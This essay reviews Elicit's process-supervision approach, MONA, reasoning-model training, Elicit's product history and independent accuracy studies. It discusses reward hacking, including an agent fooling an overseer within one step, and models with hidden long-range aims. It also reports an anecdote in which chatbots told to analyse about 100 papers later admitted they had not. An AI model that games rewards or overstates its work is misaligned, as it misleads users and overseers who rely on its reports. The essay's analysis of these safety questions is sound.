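DeepSeek's results also support some of Ought's worries. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but performance slightly worse, a small alignment tax of the usual, positive kind.

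DeepSeek also admitted that it had no reliable reward for tasks such as writing, and said that scaling up its method for them was an open challenge. Ought recommended supervising steps for those tasks, but steps may be just as hard to score as results. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, points out that flawed reasoning can still reach a right answer, and lists designing step rewards that resist gaming as a problem for future work. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) leaves open whether step supervision learned in mathematics carries over to medicine, law or biology, where errors are less clear-cut. Elicit's literature reviews are much closer to those fields than to competition mathematics.

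In mathematics, human step labels may no longer be necessary. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a small checker that learned from only 3,200 solutions, each labelled by its final result. The checker writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It averaged 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding faulty steps, and beat a step-trained checker 18 times its size, though OpenAI's older o1-mini did better. This extends what Uesato and colleagues saw in 2022 and has the same limit, because the training needs answers that someone can check.

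### Approving actions before their results are in

One part of the safety argument still holds, because it concerns which consequences a system gets credit for. Uesato and colleagues gave the example of an assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction. It could raise its score by nudging people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people grade each action by itself, a later change in their tastes adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it.

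Google DeepMind turned this into a training method in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with roughly $r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots$, the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with $r^I_t + r^A_t$, the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, so the foresight comes from the overseer instead of from trial and error.

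Suppose an agent picks papers, summarises them and is graded by readers who like clear conclusions. Ordinary training would reinforce leaving out papers that complicate the conclusion. Under MONA, the reward for choosing papers would depend only on the overseer's judgement of that choice at the time. The agent might still fool the overseer about that one choice, so the method replaces reward hacking over many steps with reward hacking within a single step, which should be easier to deal with.

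Supervising steps protects against training that gradually reinforces harmful long-range strategies, but it doesn't guarantee that a capable model has no long-range aims. Caring about the future might help a model predict what its overseer will approve, and the model could then act on those aims in a situation unlike its training. Supervising steps also doesn't limit how much hidden thinking goes into each action, whereas Ought also wanted the components to be small.

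The drawback is that the system learns to do only what an overseer can recognise as good in advance. After a week on a project, an agent may have an excellent reason to ask a supplier an odd question, but an overseer who hasn't followed the project can't tell that question from a pointless one. More thorough audits would help, but a fully thorough audit would mean redoing the work. So the method may limit the system only a little while people understand the task better than the model does, and a great deal once they don't, which is when Byun expects audits to matter most.

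### Elicit's own safety case

After the spin-out, the company made its case in three blog posts. In October 2023 Elicit named two contributions: helping people reason better about important decisions, including AI policy, and "pioneering process supervision". By showing that process-based systems work, it hoped to teach users to demand transparency, companies to provide it, and labs that build large models to support both. This repeats Ought's "existence proof" argument from 2022.

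The February 2024 post, *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, adds a commercial argument. An alignment windfall is an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to pay off within 3 to 12 months. Elicit's users stake their reputations on what they write, so the post, much like Byun on the podcast, equates a valuable product with a truthful and transparent one. The post also counts training on human feedback as a windfall, though such training usually grades finished answers, so a windfall need not involve supervising steps.

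Stuhlmüller wrote the third post, Elicit's *Against RL*, in January 2025, the month DeepSeek published its paper. He argued that reinforcement learning is "at best an intermediate step" towards safe superintelligent systems and at worst a very unsafe dead end. He called it opaque, prone to reward hacking, and wasteful of data. When a new Elicit feature fails, he wrote, he can investigate why and learn a lot from that one case, including which conclusions not to draw. He wanted AI systems to learn in this deliberate way, which he called System 2 learning.

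He didn't claim to know how. He wrote that any candidate would have to turn more computing power into better answers and allow surprising ones. One possibility was to keep the models fixed and have the system around them learn. He also expected reinforcement learning to have "many wins left". If he was right, a company that uses the best available models for its supervised steps will be using components trained in the way the 2022 essay warned against.

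## How the interview's product lessons held up, 2024 to 2026

By 2026 Elicit ran on models of that kind, and its engineers had to find ways to make them follow a procedure. Most of the practical advice in the 2024 interview applies to this problem. The founders discussed much of that advice again with Nathan Labenz in the 17 June 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution.

### From notebooks to programs

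In 2024 the founders were modelling Elicit on the systematic review, a literature review that follows a fixed, documented procedure to find all relevant studies, screen them and extract their data. Byun told Latent Space that such a review typically takes about five people more than a year. They might start with 10,000 papers, narrow them to a few hundred or to 50, and copy the key details from each.

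In Elicit's pipeline, a search engine compared the meaning of the user's question with about 200 million papers and picked out about 400 candidates, which models then ranked. The older way to rank papers is to score each one separately. Stuhlmüller thought it was much better to show a model the whole list, because you can often tell how good a paper is only by comparing it with others, and because nobody wants ten near-identical papers at the top. The user got a table with a row for each paper and could add columns, such as sample size or type of study, for Elicit to fill in.

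Notebooks, which Elicit launched on 29 March 2024, were meant to turn this kind of work into a procedure that people could extend and reuse. They were the team's fourth attempt. In early 2021 the team had GPT-3 brainstorm research questions and split each one into subquestions, which users found overwhelming. In late 2022 it tried to design something that would suit any research workflow, but never narrowed the problem enough. Then it copied computational notebooks, documents in which data scientists keep code alongside its results and can rerun it. The idea was that someone could work out a procedure on a few papers, check that it reached the right conclusions, and then run it on 10,000, which is hard to do in a chat.

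Stuhlmüller also predicted that users would at first add each step to the notebook themselves. Later, a model would predict the user's next step, and once it was right 99.9% of the time, Elicit might as well take the step without waiting for the user.

Elicit went roughly that way, although neither founter claimed 99.9% in 2026. In March or April 2025 the team began to rebuild the product around agents, which are models that choose their own next actions. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that the hard part was keeping the old pipeline's reliability without giving up what the new models could do. The team's solution was a small programming language. An agent reads the request and writes a short program in that language, for example to screen a set of papers and then extract data from all of them. Ordinary software runs the program and calls a model for each item. The agent chooses the steps,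 but it can't skip papers partway through a long list.

Byun said no other model could guarantee this. Stuhlmüller had just mentioned that Anthropic seemed to have launched a workflow feature with similar properties, so Elicit's lead here may be short.

Running the same step on every paper also doesn't guarantee that the model judges them all consistently. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, found a paper that Elicit had retrieved twice. Elicit scored one copy 4.8 and included it, and scored the other 4.1 and excluded it. Their test predates the rebuilt product, but a program that calls a language model 10,000 times can still have this problem.

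### "Young and naive"

Labenz asked how the founders' old ideas compared with the way AI companies now train reasoning models. Stuhlmüller said that "when we were young and naive" they had thought it better to know that an answer was right for the right reasons. He thought the justification for this had largely held up, but he left open how much to check the process versus the output.

His evidence was an informal test from two days earlier. The team told Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicology risks of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many each had actually analysed. In Stuhlmüller's paraphrase, the typical reply was that this was a fair question and "I did not analyze 100 papers." He blamed training that rewards convincing results, since someone who read only the finished analysis wouldn't have noticed the shortfall.

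This is an anecdote about models of mid-2026, from someone who sells an alternative. He gave no counts and didn't say explicitly how Elicit had done. The replies are also hard to take at face value, because later in the interview he complained that models back down whenever someone challenges them. A model that had read 100 papers could conceivably apologise for not reading them. A log of which files each agent opened would be much better evidence, and Elicit's engineers could presumably produce one for their own system.

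### A model for each step

The abstract summariser is the 2024 interview's best example of training a model for one step. A few searches in Elicit could require several hundred summaries, so they had to be fast and cheap and contain almost no invented content. The models of the time weren't good at this. According to Byun, their summaries were too geared towards answering the user's question and didn't stick closely enough to what the text said about it.

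In early 2023 an intern named Charlie, who had just finished his first year at the University of Warwick, wrote rules for a good summary and used them to train the summariser, following Anthropic's constitutional AI method. One rule was that everything in a summary had to appear in the abstract. Byun recalled that Charlie had it working in production about four days after Anthropic's paper came out, and users had it a week or so later. More than a year later, the founders thought it was still in use.

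By June 2026 Elicit still did "a bit of fine-tuning", in Stuhlmüller's words, but mainly to keep costs reasonable at scale. It no longer needed fine-tuning to get new behaviour out of a model, so the 2024 lesson about using it to improve quality is mostly out of date.

Elicit kept its habit of testing models on each task separately. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that he kept being shocked by how similar the leading models were, but that small differences still mattered. When Elicit compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3 Pro, he recalled, Opus extracted data more accurately, but Gemini was at least 5% better on the share of claims that the evidence directly supported. Elicit had summed up its December 2025 evaluation more simply, crediting Opus with better extraction and reports "with fewer hallucinations". The two accounts are compatible, because a claim can lack direct support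 without being made up, but a customer who read only the summary would not have learned that Gemini did better on direct support.

### Confidence flags

In 2024, Elicit also asked models to rate their confidence in their answers. If a model gave a low rating to, say, a study's sample size, the table flagged that cell so the user could check it first. swyx said that in his experience models made up their uncertainty along with everything else, and that he preferred to use the probabilities they assign internally to each next word. Byun replied on Latent Space that Elicit had found the ratings "pretty calibrated", though this varied by model. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right. Stuhlmüller added that a second model sometimes did the rating, but neither of them gave figures.

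In 2026 Stuhlmüller still preferred stated confidence to the internal probabilities, which he now called useless, but he thought the stated numbers changed far too easily under questioning. A model may give a clinical trial a 30% chance of failing, then raise that number when asked whether it has considered the average failure rate or how little research there is on the molecule. An expert would usually have considered both already. Stuhlmüller couldn't say which kinds of prompt change the numbers most, and said that knowing would make the problem easier to fix.

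This doesn't quite contradict what Byun said in 2024, because a sample size is usually printed in the paper, whereas a trial's outcome has to be forecast. A model could also be well calibrated in its first answers and still change them when someone argues with it. But Elicit wants to move from the easier kind of rating to the harder one. Byun said in June 2026 that the company was working on confidence levels for whole conclusions, such as "this treatment works", which are much closer to the kind of number Stuhlmüller distrusts.

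Elicit has had the same problem in its own engineering. By mid-2026, an automated system was making 30 to 50 code changes a week, and it had to decide which needed human review. Stuhlmüller said being right 80% of the time wasn't good enough, because nobody wants to break the product with the other 20%. The team therefore sends doubtful cases to a person.

### Checking without replaying every step

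Before models could read whole papers, Elicit's software cut each paper into chunks, found the relevant one and had a model answer from it, so the engineers knew which passage an answer came from. Once models could read the whole paper, the engineers had to find the supporting passage afterwards. Stuhlmüller wanted evidence that the model would have answered differently without that passage, not just a plausible quotation. One way to get this evidence is to delete the passage and ask again, but that takes a lot of compute.

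In 2026 Byun connected this work to ICE, the Interactive Composition Explorer, which Ought had built in about 2021. ICE displayed the many model calls behind an answer so that people could inspect them, and she thinks it was probably the first tool of its kind. The team learned from it that reading through the steps in order is a poor way to find mistakes, because it amounts to doing the work again and gets slower as the work grows. She now favours checks that cut across the steps, such as changing an input to see how much the conclusion moves, or looking for claims that contradict each other.

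This differs from the 2024 pitch, in which auditors would follow an explicit process and spot-check it. Stuhlmüller described the aim as a certificate in the finished output that lets a reader confirm that the right reasoning took place. Mathematics has formal proofs for this, but most other subjects have nothing comparable, and he called the field very underdeveloped. Software can already provide partial evidence by recording which files and passages an agent opened. If an agent judges a paper's conclusions without opening the methods section, a reader can discount that judgment, whatever reasoning the agent writes out.

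Some answers have no short proof. One paper is enough to show that a claim has been refuted, but to show that no paper refutes it, the agent has to show that its search would have found a refutation if there were one. Stuhlmüller gave this example when Labenz asked whether better models would make Elicit's scaffolding unnecessary, and I think it is the best argument for checking process in either interview.

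Stuhlmüller described a related weakness to Latent Space in 2024, saying that models were poor at representing what is going on in a situation. He repeated the complaint in Elicit's May 2026 post *Planning is unsolved*, where he argued that judging a plan means judging the process behind it. Elicit is now trying to have models build an explicit picture of a subject, such as a causal diagram or a spreadsheet, and update it as they read. He became interested in this after using Elicit to research a friend's cancer, when he found about 5,000 relevant papers but had no good way to reason over them. He called the work ongoing research and said he didn't want to claim that Elicit had solved the problem. Checking such a picture for consistency also won't catch every error, since a picture built from the wrong papers can still be consistent.

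### How accurate is Elicit?

Lau and Golder ran the most informative independent test of whether Elicit finds the right papers. Between 24 February and 11 March 2025, they gave Elicit Pro the questions from four existing reviews, on vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. For each question, Elicit screened the 500 papers it ranked most relevant, using criteria the researchers had adjusted to match the original review.

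On average, Elicit ended up with 39.5% of the eligible studies, while the original searches had found 94.5%. Lau and Golder put the minimum for a systematic review at 90%. But Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the original teams had missed, and they recommend it as a supplement to ordinary searching.

They also praise Elicit's precision, since 41.8% of the papers it accepted were eligible, compared with 7.55% of those found by the original searches. That comparison is unfair to the original teams because it uses Elicit's list after screening but theirs before screening. Before screening, only about 6% of Elicit's 500 candidates per question were eligible, close to the original average.

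The counts for each case show that Elicit lost papers both when finding candidates and when screening them. The original reviews included 195 publications, and 104 of them (53%) were among Elicit's candidates. Its screening then kept 70 of those 104 (67%). In its own evaluation of the feature, published the same month, Elicit reported that it correctly kept 94% of papers at screening. The gap between the two screening results is large, though four reviews are a small sample.

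On 6 May 2026 Elicit announced much better results "across 994 Cochrane reviews". Cochrane is an organisation known for rigorous systematic reviews of health research. The method appears in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, four of whom work at Pfizer and four at Elicit. They tested each stage separately, using Cochrane's published decisions as the right answers. In the table, sensitivity is the share of eligible papers that Elicit kept, and specificity is the share of ineligible papers that it rejected.

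| Stage | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 888 reviews, 7,532 studies | 95.0% of included studies found |
| Abstract screening | 108 reviews, 6,093 papers | 96.9% sensitivity, 92.5% specificity |
| Full-text screening | 74 reviews, 377 papers | 99.5% sensitivity, 70.1% specificity |
| Data extraction | 28 reviews, 319 tasks | 95.6% accuracy |

The headline number of reviews therefore describes the search test fairly well but hardly applies to the extraction test. The extraction test also covered only methods, participants and interventions, and left out the results that a meta-analysis needs. Nobody ran the stages together, but if the losses at each stage were independent, a full review would keep about 0.95 × 0.969 × 0.995, or 92%, of the eligible studies, just above Lau and Golder's 90%.

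The fairest comparison for judging how much the search improved uses the two Cochrane reviews in the 2025 test, where Elicit's candidates included 56 of 89 publications, or 63%. Part of the rise to 95% probably comes from looking at more papers, since Elicit stopped at 500 in early 2025 and allowed up to 40,000 per review by May 2026. Tang and colleagues don't report how many papers each search returned, which makes the 95% recall hard to interpret. They also used the titles of finished reviews as queries and counted only studies with a working digital identifier, which may have made the task easier. The search has very likely improved, but rerunning Lau and Golder's four cases would take little work and give outsiders better evidence than another test by the company.

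Lau and Golder's other objection was that nobody could reproduce the first step, in which Elicit chose its 500 papers. Elicit conceded in May 2026 that searching by meaning is less transparent and reproducible than searching by keyword. It had added keyword searches the previous October, and now recommends starting with them and then searching by meaning to catch what they miss. The change was important because Elicit sells its process as transparent.

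Independent evidence on data extraction is more favourable but mixed, and it also concerns older versions. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, found that Elicit matched the human reviewer in 20.7% of cases and extracted more in 29.3%. In the other half it matched only partly or deviated. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, from July 2025, reports precision and recall of around 90% for both Elicit and ChatGPT, with no statistically significant difference between them. On the variables specific to each review, Elicit scored 77% and ChatGPT 80%. These results don't support Elicit's selling point that it does this better than a general chatbot.

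The errors can be rare in ordinary use when people check the output. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes* (2026) reports that Elicit's drafts from autumn 2025 differed from the human extraction in about 0.9% of fields, though the differences occurred in 3 of the 15 studies.

### Customers and spending

Stuhlmüller argued in 2024 that AI products lacked a good way for users to spend more to get better answers. Answering a casual question about creatine shouldn't cost much, but a systematic review replaces months of human work, so it could justify "let's say, $100,000" of computing. Elicit charged by credits. Summarizing an abstract with an open-source model was cheap, while extra columns or a high-accuracy mode that also read tables cost more.

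In February 2025 Elicit announced that it had raised $22 million at a $100 million valuation, in a round led by Spark Capital and Footwork. It reported that more than 400,000 researchers used it each month, about twice its September 2023 figure, and said it would expand beyond academic research.

Academics and other individuals were still the largest group of users in mid-2026, but Elicit had shifted its attention to drug companies. In *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an Elicit investor update from April, Stuhlmüller wrote that the company had agreements with about 30% of the top 20. He named health economics, which estimates whether a drug is worth its price, as the best fit so far. Two months later Byun said that most of the pharmaceutical work was in early-stage research, where biologists rank thousands of genes or possible drug targets, so the best fit may not be the biggest business.

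The argument about spending has held up better for these customers than for individuals. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that Elicit mostly replaces outside services, on which drug companies spend far more than the computing costs. Stuhlmüller was spending about $2,000 a week on models and thought he might double or triple that, but not go much further. He didn't use the faster, more expensive versions because the gain was too small for most tasks. Elicit's agents now work in a similar way, with one capable model passing simpler tasks to cheaper ones.

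Selling to drug companies also makes it harder to defend Byun's 2024 claim that Elicit makes money only if it helps people discover the truth. Stuhlmüller acknowledged in the investor update that health economics is "significantly about persuasion", because a company has to convince the authorities that its drug is worthwhile. He suggested that Elicit could partly address this by also helping regulators, so that both sides would have to reason better.
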